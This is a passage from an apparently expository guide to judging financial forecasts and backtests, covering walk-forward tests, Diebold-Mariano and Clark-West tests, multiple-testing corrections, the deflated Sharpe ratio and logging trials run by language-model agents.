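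In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Rossi and Inoue (2012) found the same problem with the length of the fitting window. They solve it by evaluating the forecasts over a wide range of window lengths, with critical values that account for the search. Hansen and Timmermann propose a similar correction for the split date.

The analyst can also chart the results by subtracting the model's squared error from the benchmark's each week and plotting the running total. Welch and Goyal popularised this method in a 2008 paper on forecasting the stock market. In the four-week example, the running total is 0.88, 0.00, −1.34 and then 2.56. The line rises when the model beats the benchmark, so a reader can see how the result would change with a different start or end date. It is a bad sign if the whole rise comes from one or two weeks.

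Results can depend on the dates tested even when there are many test periods. In *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading*, Deep, Deep and Lamptey (2025) ran a rolling walk-forward test of five types of trading signal on 100 US shares, with 34 test periods between 2015 and 2024. The system earned 0.55% a year, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.34). Returns were slightly negative from 2015 to 2019 and positive from 2020 to 2024. They conclude that the signals need volatile markets to work. That may be right, but a researcher who divides the years into good and bad after seeing the results can nearly always find such an explanation, so this one needs its own test on later data.

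The choice of score also matters. In Quantpedia's *Does More History Help?* (2026), Julian Jalsovsky studied a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobserved states, such as calm or crisis, and infers the state from observable data. The data were weekly measures of volatility, drawdowns, credit spreads and the performance of defensive shares relative to cyclical ones. Jalsovsky fitted four versions that differed only in the start date of their training data (1970, 1980, 1990 or 2000). All four were trained on data up to 2009 and tested on data from 2010 to 2023.

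Versions trained on shorter histories scored best on likelihood, a standard measure of how probable the test data are according to the fitted model. But Jalsovsky found that they failed to capture crisis regimes. When he judged the models by how stable their regimes were, whether they made economic sense and how well trading on them worked, the version trained from 1970 performed best.

The test window probably contributed to this disagreement. Markets were calm for most of 2010 to 2023, and the crash of 2020 was short, so a model could score well without describing a long crisis well. A window that included 2008 might have ranked the versions differently. Jalsovsky concludes that the choice of window and score determines the result.

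The case for the longest history is plausible but not settled. "Economic sense" leaves much to judgement, and a researcher with four models and several scores can often find a score that favours the preferred model. Jalsovsky held back the data from 2024 onwards, which can provide a fair test if the deciding score is fixed before anyone looks at them.

### A walk-forward test can be searched too

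If the analyst puts all 40 versions through the walk-forward test and reports the best, its 52 forecasts are no longer out-of-sample, even though each used only past data. If all 40 versions were useless and their forecasts unrelated, the best would still get about 34 of 52 weeks right on average, a hit rate of 65%. Similar versions would inflate the hit rate less, because they would mostly be right in the same weeks.

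Automated searches make this mistake on a much larger scale. The optimiser that Santoni and colleagues describe starts with 50 sets of parameters and improves them over 20 generations, so it can evaluate hundreds of candidates in one run. It can score each candidate by CPCV, which eliminates rules that work only on their own training data. But the winner's score is the highest of many noisy estimates, so it still overstates future performance, and more so as the search gets longer. Santoni and colleagues' solution is to judge the winner by a separate measure that the search didn't try to maximise.

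A safer arrangement is to use the walk-forward test for development and keep a final hold-out that no version touches until the choice is made. In *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework*, a strategy must pass its walk-forward stage before the researcher opens the last block of data. This is easy with six decades of weekly data, as in Jalsovsky's study, but hard with 156 weeks, because dividing the last 52 between two tests would leave only 26 for each. With so little data, the analyst does better to choose among the 40 versions using only the first 104 weeks and then run the walk-forward test on the chosen one. None of the other 39 can then be selected for a lucky result in the last 52 weeks, so the 29 correct directions count as a single attempt.

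## Judge whether the out-of-sample result beats chance

The analyst's model predicted the direction correctly in 29 of the 52 later weeks. How good that is depends on what a forecaster without skill would have scored in the same weeks, and there are several ways to define such a forecaster.

### Against a coin

The binomial test takes as its null hypothesis that each forecast has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others. The probability of at least k correct forecasts out of n is then

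p = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k weeks out of n. For 29 or more out of 52, p is 0.24, so a coin would do at least as well in about one year out of four. To get p below 0.05, the model would have needed 33 correct weeks, a hit rate of 63.5%. (The threshold is higher if several models reach this test.)

The result is equally compatible with the model's in-sample hit rate of 61.5%. If that were the true rate, the expected score would be 32, and the probability of scoring 29 or fewer would also be 0.24. A 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 42% to 68%.

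The binomial test is misleading if the forecast periods overlap, because 52 forecasts then contain far fewer than 52 independent results. The test also assumes that the analyst chose the number of forecasts in advance. Someone who runs it at the end of each year for five years, and stops the first time p is below 0.05, will accept a useless model about one time in eight.

### Against a market that usually rises

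If the index rose in 29 of the 52 weeks, a forecast of "up" every week would also have got 29 right. Rises are more common over longer periods, so a coin flip becomes a worse standard. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, investigated a version of Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM that seemed to predict the direction of share prices over about six months with roughly 80% accuracy. That figure came from only about 45 forecasts. When Cheung recreated the conditions on a full set of shares, the model got 62.6% right and "always up" got 70.4%. Both figures are probably a little high because the data covered only companies that are in the index today.

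Cheung therefore reports the model's hit rate minus the hit rate of always predicting "up". For the analyst this difference is zero, but the comparison depends on fewer weeks than it seems to. Suppose the forecasts and outcomes were as follows.

| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model forecast "up" | 19 | 13 | 32 |
| Model forecast "down" | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 29 | 23 | 52 |

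The model and "always up" made the same forecast in 32 weeks and different forecasts in the other 20, when each was right ten times. McNemar's test, which Cheung applies, uses only these disagreements. At the six-month horizon, each of Cheung's test periods had between 3 and 20 disagreements, so Cheung did not claim significance.

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, ask instead whether the forecast directions are related to the market's directions at all. Their null hypothesis is that the two are independent. Let p be the hit rate, p_y the share of weeks in which the market rose and p_z the share in which the model forecast a rise. Under independence the expected hit rate is

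p* = p_y p_z + (1 − p_y)(1 − p_z)

and the test statistic, as the Python library statsmodels calculates it, is

S = (p − p*) / √(v − w)

v = p*(1 − p*) / n

w = [(2p_y − 1)² p_z(1 − p_z) + (2p_z − 1)² p_y(1 − p_y)] / n

If the model has no predictive ability, S approximately follows a standard normal distribution. In the table, p_y is 29/52 and p_z is 32/52, so p* is 0.5133, or 26.7 correct weeks. S is (0.5577 − 0.5133)/0.0670, or 0.66, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25. This p-value is almost the same as the binomial one because the model forecast a fall fairly often. If it had forecast a rise in 48 of the 52 weeks and still got 29 right, the expected number of correct weeks would have been 28.5 and the p-value 0.40.

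The normal approximation is rough for a table this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts every possible arrangement with the same totals, gives a p-value of 0.35 for the table above. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is undefined for a model that always forecasts the same direction (Real Statistics, *Pesaran-Timmermann Test*), because its forecasts don't vary. The p-value can also be too low if forecasts and market directions both come in long runs. The test gives a 0.1% move the same weight as a 5% move, so a model can pass it and still lose money.

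### Comparing forecast errors

A test on squared errors takes the size of the moves into account. Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard one in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). For each week, the analyst subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's and calls the result d. The null hypothesis is that the expected value of d is zero, meaning that the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run. With P forecasts, the statistic is

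DM = √P × (average of d) / σ

For forecasts one period ahead, σ is the standard deviation of d. For forecasts h periods ahead, successive errors overlap, so σ² also includes twice the sum of the first h − 1 autocovariances of d (the covariances between d and its earlier values). A positive DM favours the model. The original test compares DM with the normal distribution.

That makes the test too lenient in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying DM by

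√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and comparing the result with a t-distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose that over the 52 weeks the benchmark's average squared error was 6.76 and the model's was 6.83, which gives an out-of-sample R² of −1%, and that d had a standard deviation of 4.0. DM is then √52 × (−0.07)/4.0, or −0.13. The correction factor of √(51/52), or 0.99, barely changes it, and the one-sided p-value is 0.55. With 52 overlapping forecasts of 13-week returns, the factor would be 0.76, and an apparently significant DM of 2.0 would shrink to 1.5.

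The test should be one-sided if the question is whether the model is better, because a two-sided test also gives a low p-value when the model is significantly worse. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) uses a one-sided test to compare several large forecasting models with a random walk. For most pairs of model and asset, the test found no significant improvement.

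Diebold stresses that the test needs only the two sets of forecast errors, so it can be used on forecasts from a survey or an undisclosed model as easily as on those from a regression. The test assumes that the average and variance of d stay the same over time, and he recommends plotting d to check. If a crash in the middle of the test period produced most of the difference in accuracy, the p-value is weak evidence of how the forecasts compare in ordinary weeks.

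### Why robust standard errors reject too often

If d is correlated from week to week, its plain standard deviation gives the wrong standard error. The usual solution is a robust standard error such as Newey and West's, which adds autocovariances with weights that decline at longer lags. In short samples, however, using this robust standard error often makes a useless model look significant.

Part of the reason is that the analyst has to measure deviations from the sample average. These always sum to zero, so a positive deviation has to be offset by negative ones elsewhere, which pushes the estimated autocovariances down. Adding all of them with full weight would give a variance of exactly zero, whatever the data. With 52 uncorrelated values of d and weights that fall to zero over ten weeks, the estimated variance is on average 18% too low. The estimate is also noisy, and the usual critical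 value of 1.96 makes no allowance for that.

Shin and Schor (2026) measured the effect in *ForeComp*, using simulations with 75 forecasts and tests that should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. For forecasts one period ahead, a robust test with long lags and normal critical values rejected it 9.9% of the time. For forecasts 12 periods ahead, the original Diebold–Mariano test rejected it 16% of the time, and the small-sample correction lowered this only to 10.8%.

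A better remedy is "fixed-smoothing" inference, which keeps the long lags and raises the critical value to allow for noise in the variance estimate. In the same simulations it rejected between 4.4% and 5.2% of the time, with no meaningful loss of ability to detect real differences. For 52 forecasts and ten lags, the two-sided 5% critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.54. The higher critical value can reverse a conclusion. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of US output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. A standard robust test gave a statistic of 2.24, which is significant against 1.96, but the fixed-smoothing version gave 2.26, which is below its critical value of about 2.64.

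Nikolopoulos warns of over-rejection even with 252 days, a year of daily data. When a test uses very few forecasts, each made several periods ahead, the original variance formula can produce a negative number. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happened in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts made six periods ahead, and in over 40% with eight forecasts.

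*Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) fitted several growth curves to Bitcoin's price and forecast from 11 yearly starting points. The curve that fitted best in-sample was among the worst at long horizons, while a simple power law beat every standard baseline 12 to 24 months ahead, with p-values below 0.05. The ranking is interesting, but the p-values are probably too low because they rely on Newey–West standard errors and the 11 starting points contain only about five separate two-year periods.

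The analyst forecasts one week ahead, so the plain standard deviation and the t-distribution are a reasonable default. If volatility clustering still makes d autocorrelated, the fixed-smoothing test is safer than Newey–West with a cutoff of 1.96.

### When the model contains its benchmark

The analyst's regression and the benchmark are nested models, because the regression forecasts the average return, as the benchmark does, when all eight weights are zero. Estimation error gives a useless model of the analyst's size an expected DM statistic of about −1 over 52 weeks, instead of 0, so it exceeds the one-sided 5% cutoff of 1.645 only about once in 200 tests.

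Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this handicap. Their null hypothesis is that the extra predictors have true weights of zero. Using r for the return, b for the benchmark forecast and f for the model's forecast, each week gives

g = (r − b)² − (r − f)² + (f − b)²

The last term adds back the error expected from useless predictors. The test divides the average of g by its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the result is above 1.645. The formula simplifies to g = 2(r − b)(f − b), so the test checks whether the market tends to beat its average when the model forecasts that it will.

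In the example with average squared errors of 6.76 and 6.83, suppose the squared difference between the two forecasts averages 0.56. The average of g is then −0.07 + 0.56, or 0.49. If g has a standard deviation of 3.9, its standard error is 3.9/√52, or 0.54. The statistic is 0.91 and the p-value is 0.18. The model's forecasts were slightly worse than the benchmark's, but there is weak evidence, well short of significance, that its predictors contain information.

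Clark and West found a similar pattern in real data when they forecast the S&P 500's monthly return above cash from its dividend-price ratio, for 492 months from 1964 to 2004. With an expanding window, the model's average squared error was 19.14 and the benchmark's was 18.91. After the adjustment, the test statistic was 1.17, a little below the 1.282 needed for significance at the 10% level.

A significant Clark–West result means that the predictors probably have some relation to returns, which someone with much more data might be able to use. It is easily misread as showing that the model's forecasts are better than the benchmark's, which it doesn't. Out-of-sample R² and the Diebold–Mariano test are more relevant to deciding whether to trade on the forecasts as they stand.

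The cutoffs are also approximate. In Clark and West's simulations, a test at the 10% level rejected a true null hypothesis 5% to 10% of the time. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) reports larger distortions and notes that the use of normal cutoffs has not been formally justified. Clark and West tried only one or four extra predictors, so a result just past the cutoff is weak evidence for a model with eight.

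### How many weeks a test needs

A one-sided 5% test has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of telling a true hit rate q from 50%, if the number of forecasts is

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

Here 1.645 is the cutoff that a coin exceeds 5% of the time, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. If q is 55%, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241, and n is (1.241/0.05)², or about 616 weeks, which is nearly 12 years. The table repeats the calculation for other hit rates and adds the chance that a model gets the 33 correct weeks needed to pass a 52-week test.

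| True hit rate | Weeks needed | Years | Chance of passing a 52-week test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,862 | 74 | 6% |
| 55% | 616 | 12 | 14% |
| 60% | 153 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 65% | 67 | 1.3 | 65% |
| 70% | 37 | 0.7 | 88% |

Real edges are probably near the top of this table. By Zhang's formula, the weekly R² of about 0.1% that seemed plausible for stock returns corresponds to a hit rate of about 52%. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tested nine models on cryptocurrencies, currencies and stock indices, and found average hit rates between 49.6% and 50.9%. Even if 50.9% were a true hit rate and not just the luckiest of 54 averages, confirming it would take about 18,000 independent forecasts.

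Sharpe ratios lead to a similar conclusion. As Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, explains, the Sharpe ratio is the t-statistic for an average return of zero, divided by the square root of the number of observations. With an annual ratio, the expected t-statistic is therefore approximately

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns for an expected t of 2, because √years must equal 2/0.5, or 4. Even then, t would fall below 2 about half the time by chance. Pav's rule for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level gives 6.2 divided by the squared ratio, or about 25 years. If investors run this one-sided test after one year, a fund manager needs a true ratio of about 1.65 for an even chance of passing. Positive autocorrelation in returns makes the t-statistic too large, by about 10% if the correlation is 0.1.

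This only tests whether a strategy earned more than cash. The US stock market has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.37, and it takes much longer to show that a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 is better than the market. If the strategy's returns have a correlation of 0.8 with the market's, it takes about a century of data for the expected t-statistic of the difference to reach 2.

Testing the model on more markets helps less than the number of markets suggests when their returns are correlated. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) studied 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds whose returns had an average correlation of 0.50. For a rule that takes the same side in all of them, 29 such funds provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. A calculation made before the main experiment showed that comparing portfolios would take roughly 37 years of data, so the study planted known effects in the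 data instead. Adding funds can help more when the model forecasts which fund will beat the others, because the funds' common movement cancels out.

### What a one-year test can settle

A 52-week test is good at exposing exaggerated claims. If the model's true hit rate were 80%, the probability of 29 or fewer correct weeks would be about one in 15,000. If it were 70%, the probability would be about 2%.

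The test is bad at confirming small edges. A model with a true hit rate of 55% would fail it 86% of the time, so a p-value of 0.24 doesn't show that the model is useless. Even a model that passes may have no edge. Suppose one model in ten that reaches this stage has a true hit rate of 55% and the rest do no better than chance. About 14% of the models with an edge would pass, as would 3.5% of the others, so only about 30% of the models that passed would have an edge. Their measured hit rates would also be far above 55%, since a model needs at least 63.5% to pass.

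## Correct for the number of models tried

The analyst's R² of 0.15 had a p-value of 0.044, but that calculation doesn't account for the other regressions the analyst tried. If someone fits 40 useless models that are independent of each other, the probability that at least one will have a p-value of 0.044 or lower is 1 − 0.956⁴⁰, or about 83%. The best of the 40 would typically have an R² of about 0.17, so the analyst's best model fits slightly worse than one would expect from luck alone.

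The analyst chose the version before looking at the 52 later weeks, so only the in-sample results need this correction. The first step is to count the trials.

### What counts as a trial

A trial is any version of a model whose result somebody looked at, whether or not they reported it. The number of trials grows quickly because choices multiply. Five sets of predictors, four lags and two transformations of the data make 40 versions. Trying three start dates raises the count to 120, and repeating everything on two stock indices raises it to 240. Different fitting windows would multiply it again. Versions that the analyst dropped after a glance at a chart also count, because the analyst would have kept considering them if the chart had looked better. Rerunning a model after fixing a coding error isn't a new trial if the analyst would have fixed the error whatever the result.

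An analyst might tune one choice at a time, picking the best of the five predictor sets, then the best of the four lags for that set, then the better of the two transformations. This takes only nine different regressions, but different data could have led to any of the 40 combinations, so 40 is the safe number of models to correct for.

The numbers of options for the day-of-the-month trading rule's four settings multiply in the same way. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 22 entry days, two directions, 20 holding periods and 23 stop-loss levels, which make about 20,000 versions of the rule.

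### Versions that resemble each other

Two versions that differ only in one lag make nearly the same forecasts, so the second gives luck little extra opportunity. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would give luck the same opportunity. Nikolopoulos estimates it from the correlations between the versions' test statistics:

effective number = N² / (sum of all N² squared correlations, including each version's correlation of 1 with itself)

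If the 40 versions all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the squared correlations sum to 40 + 1,560 × 0.25, or 430, and the effective number is 1,600/430, or 3.7. That is too low for judging the best result. With equal correlations of 0.5, the expected best score is √0.5 times that of 40 independent trials, or about the same as that of ten. Nikolopoulos cautions that the formula doesn't describe the best result for every pattern of correlations. If the analyst's 40 versions are equivalent to ten independent trials, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.044 is about 36%, so such a result is still unremarkable.

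Santoni and colleagues estimate the effective number from each version's settings instead of its results. This is convenient, but very different settings can produce almost the same trades. Resampling the whole search avoids the problem because it reproduces the correlations between versions.

### When nobody kept count

Readers of a published model rarely know how many versions were tried before it, and the author may not know either. CFA Institute (2016), summarising a method for correcting Sharpe ratios, notes that the user has to assume a number of tests. *QuantCortex* (2026), which proposes checks for financial backtests, is more cautious. If the record of trials is incomplete, it reports ordinary results and intervals and states that they apply only to the strategies in the study.

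A reader can also calculate how many independent trials of useless models would give an even chance of at least one p-value as low as p. The number is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p). For the analyst's p-value of 0.044, it is about 15, which anyone could run in an afternoon. For a p-value of 0.0001, it is about 6,900, which is implausible for someone working by hand but easy for an automated search.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

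Suppose an analyst tests five predictors separately and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.600. Without correction, four are significant at the 5% level. The table shows the threshold that three standard corrections set for each p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
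| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bonferroni divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here five, and applies the resulting limit of 0.01 to every p-value. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and divides 0.05 by the number of tests not yet passed, so the limits are 0.05/5, 0.05/4 and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit, which here is 0.028. Both methods keep the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive, at 5% or less however the tests are correlated. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

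Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Its limit for the i-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × i/5. It accepts the predictor with the largest p-value that is within its limit, here 0.028, and every predictor with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version that allows any kind of correlation divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, and would accept only the first predictor.

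Benjamini–Hochberg suits someone screening many signals who can tolerate a few false positives. The analyst will rely on a single model, so the familywise error rate is more relevant. With 40 versions, the Bonferroni p-value threshold is 0.00125, and an eight-predictor regression on 104 weeks would need an R² of about 0.23 to meet it.

### The expected best of N useless trials

For trading rules, it is easier to work with Sharpe ratios. The annual Sharpe ratio of a rule with no skill, measured over y years, varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Multiplying it by √y therefore gives a draw from the standard normal distribution, and correcting for N rules tried means estimating how large the largest of N such draws will be.

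The probability that all N independent draws fall below x is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one draw does. As N grows, this approaches a known curve, the Gumbel distribution. Its mean gives the approximation that Bailey and colleagues prove in their 2014 paper:

expected best annual Sharpe ratio ≈ [a + 0.577 × (b − a)] / √y

Here a is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, b is the level it exceeds with probability 1/(N × 2.718), and 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. For 40 trials, a is 1.96 and b is 2.36, so the expected largest draw is 1.96 + 0.577 × 0.40, or 2.19. Over two years, the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is 2.19/√2, or about 1.55. The next table gives other cases.

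| Useless trials | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 2.19 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.79 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 2.73 | 2.23 |

The first few trials inflate the best result the most. With two years of data, going from one trial to ten raises the expected best annualised Sharpe ratio from zero to 1.11, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43. A rough count of trials is therefore much better than none.

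Bailey and colleagues also solve the formula for y, which gives the minimum backtest length. This is the number of years needed to keep the expected best of N useless trials down to a chosen Sharpe ratio:

minimum years ≈ (expected largest draw / chosen ratio)²

For a ratio of 1, 40 trials need at least 2.19², or 4.8, years of data. Five years allow 45 independent trials, and two years allow only seven. A backtest longer than the minimum can still be overfit.

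Santoni and colleagues warn against confusing this with the minimum track record length, which is how long a single strategy's record must be for its Sharpe ratio to differ significantly from zero. That length doesn't account for the number of models tried. For an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6 and normally distributed returns, it is only about 57 weeks.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine the correction for multiple trials with one for returns that aren't normally distributed. The formula is

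DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, SR₀ is the highest per-period Sharpe ratio expected from N useless trials, and T is the number of periods. Normally distributed returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Suppose the best of the analyst's 40 versions had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over the 104 weeks.

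1. The weekly ratio is 1.6/√52, or 0.222.
2. The expected best of 40 useless trials is 1.55 a year, or 0.215 a week.
3. The last square root in the formula is √(1 + 0.5 × 0.222²), or 1.012.
4. Without deflation, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives Φ(0.222 × √103/1.012) = Φ(2.22), or about 99%.
5. With deflation, it gives Φ((0.222 − 0.215) × √103/1.012) = Φ(0.07), or about 53%.

A ratio that looked almost certain to be above zero is therefore about what we would expect from the luckiest of 40 useless versions. If the returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the undeflated figure would fall to 97% and the deflated figure would hardly change. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 versions of a rule for trading Pepsi shares against Coca-Cola's. It also found that non-normal returns made almost no difference to the best version's Sharpe ratio of 0.28. The deflated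 figure for that version was 42%.

The 53% is the probability that a strategy with a true ratio of 1.55 would have scored below 1.6. It is not the probability that the strategy works, and *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists this kind of misreading among the five most common errors in interpreting Sharpe ratios.

Requiring a deflated figure of 95% is also stricter than it sounds. With 40 versions and two years of data, the best version would need an annual ratio of about 2.8 to pass, although only one in twenty searches over 40 useless versions would produce a best ratio above about 2.2. The bar is higher because passing requires evidence that the true ratio exceeds the average best ratio from 40 useless versions, not just that it exceeds zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 would almost never pass, so failing the test is weak evidence against a strategy.

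#### The spread between trials

SR₀ depends on how much Sharpe ratios vary between trials. The steps above used the theoretical spread, which is what pure noise would produce. The original method uses the observed spread, which also includes real differences between versions, so a few very bad versions can raise the threshold for the best one. Santoni and colleagues switched to the theoretical spread after testing it in simulations. With that change, the deflated Sharpe ratio alone ranked skilled strategies above unskilled ones almost as reliably as their five-part score did.

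The theoretical spread also helps when the old results are missing or aren't Sharpe ratios. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, could rerun only seven of its variants and used their spread for the whole search. It acknowledges that this is an approximation, since other trials varied more than those seven.

#### Estimating what the winner is worth

An investor may care less about passing a test than about how good the winner really is. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared several ways of estimating this in simulated searches of 10 to 1,000 strategies. The James–Stein estimator did best overall, although it did less well when the true ratios fell into two separate groups. It moves the winner's ratio towards the average of all the versions:

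estimate = average + s × (best − average)

s = 1 − (N − 2) × v / S

Here v is the variance of each ratio due to noise, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the N ratios and their average. If s is negative, it is set to zero. For annual ratios over two years, v is 0.5. If the analyst's 40 ratios averaged 0.3 and S was 24, s would be 1 − 38 × 0.5/24, or 0.21, and the estimate for the winner would be 0.57 instead of 1.6. If the versions differed only as much as noise would produce, s would be close to zero and the best estimate would be about 0.3. The method requires the results of every version, which is another reason to keep them.

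### Should the hurdle be a t-statistic of 3?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied these corrections to a whole field, cataloguing 316 published factors (characteristics said to explain why some shares earn more than others). They concluded that a newly discovered factor should have a t-statistic above 3.0, because the customary 2.0 is too lenient after so many attempts. This conclusion now appears in course notes such as *Backtesting and Validation*.

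A t-statistic of 3.0 has a two-sided p-value of 0.0027, which passes a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level for about 18 tests. The threshold would be 3.2 for 40 tests and 3.8 for 316. So 3.0 isn't especially strict, and it is far too lenient for a computer search through thousands of rules.

There are several objections to a general hurdle of 3.0. Andrew Chen (2024), in *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to Be Raised?*, points out that journals seldom publish results that miss the existing hurdle, so anyone calculating a new one has to guess how many failures there were and what they looked like. The data provide little evidence about which guess is right. Another objection is that many factors are closely related, so treating them as separate tests overcorrects. Nikolopoulos cites work by Jensen and colleagues, who account for this dependence and reach a more favourable view of published factors.

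A higher hurdle also rejects more real effects. If a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5, it takes 36 years of data to reach an expected t-statistic of 3, compared with 16 years to reach 2. Harvey, Liu and Zhu accept a lower hurdle for a factor derived from theory than for one found by searching. A hurdle of 3.0 is a reasonable default when the number of earlier tests is unknown, but an analyst who has a count should use it to set the hurdle.

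Harvey and Liu (2013) express the correction as a "haircut" to the reported Sharpe ratio. Their method converts the ratio into a p-value, corrects that for the number of tests, and converts the result back into a Sharpe ratio. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests, a ratio of 1.6 shrinks to about 0.05 if it was measured over two years, but only to about 1.36 if it was measured over ten. A fixed discount, such as halving every backtest's Sharpe ratio, would be too lenient for the two-year record and too harsh for the ten-year one.

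### Combining the best signals

Many strategies add several signals into one score, such as a company's profitability plus its earnings growth minus its debt. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) shows that this creates its own bias, because the researcher usually gives each signal the sign that worked in the past. Every signal then contributes a positive past return, even if all of them are random.

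If k signals have uncorrelated returns and equal weights, the t-statistic of the combination is the sum of their t-statistics divided by √k. Five signals with t-statistics of 1, none significant on its own, combine to 5/√5, or about 2.2. Novy-Marx confirmed this by generating 10,000 sets of random signals and using them to pick real US shares from 1993 to 2014.

Choosing the best signals makes the bias much worse. Keeping the best five of ten useless signals gives an expected t-statistic of about 2.8. In the tests on real shares, the best three of ten needed a t-statistic of almost 4 to be significant at the 5% level, and the best seven of 100 needed almost 7.

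Novy-Marx's rule of thumb is that combining the best k of n signals biases the result almost as much as picking the single best of nᵏ. For the best three of ten, nᵏ is 1,000, whereas the exact calculation gives 164. The gap matters less than it appears to because the t-statistic hurdle rises slowly with the number of trials, from about 3.6 for 164 to about 4.1 for 1,000.

The F-test on the analyst's regression already allows for the choice of signs, because it counts one coefficient for each predictor. A composite score with equal weights appears to have no fitted coefficients, so readers can easily overlook the choice of signs. A score in which every component worked well in the past is as suspicious as a regression table in which every predictor is significant. Novy-Marx recommends judging each signal on its own evidence before combining it with others.

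### When a machine does the searching

Language-model agents can propose, test and refine trading rules with little supervision, which leads to many trials, but they can also make the number of trials easier to record. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system that routes every test an agent runs through one program, which logs it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for US shares using data from 2017 to 2021, and the log reached 102 trials. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. The expected best ratio from 102 trials of useless strategies was 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares.

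Gencay's results also show two limits of deflation. When he planted a rule that used the next day's returns, it had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated figure of 100%, so the method can't detect leakage. Holding the shares earned the same returns in two experiments, but its deflated figure was 99% in the first and 45% in the second, because the second included a large and varied search. Gencay notes that nobody had searched for this benchmark, so correcting for the search lowers its figure too much.

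When the test period is short and many trials have been logged, almost no strategy can pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it evaluated strategies on 139 days of data, and the threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. The study had specified those strategies in advance, and by Gencay's reasoning a hypothesis fixed before the test needs almost no deflation. That seems right if the earlier trials used none of the test data.

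#### Tests that stay valid when checked repeatedly

The corrections so far assume that the search is finished and the number of trials is known. But an agent decides what to try next after seeing earlier results, checks its candidates daily and stops when one looks good. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a procedure called Promote for this situation.

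Each candidate starts with evidence of 1 on the day the agent registers it. After every period, the procedure multiplies the evidence by 1 + λY, where Y is the candidate's return after costs, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is a bet size between 0 and 1 fixed beforehand. The published version averages the results for five bet sizes. If the candidate has never had an edge, its evidence is not expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often anyone checks.

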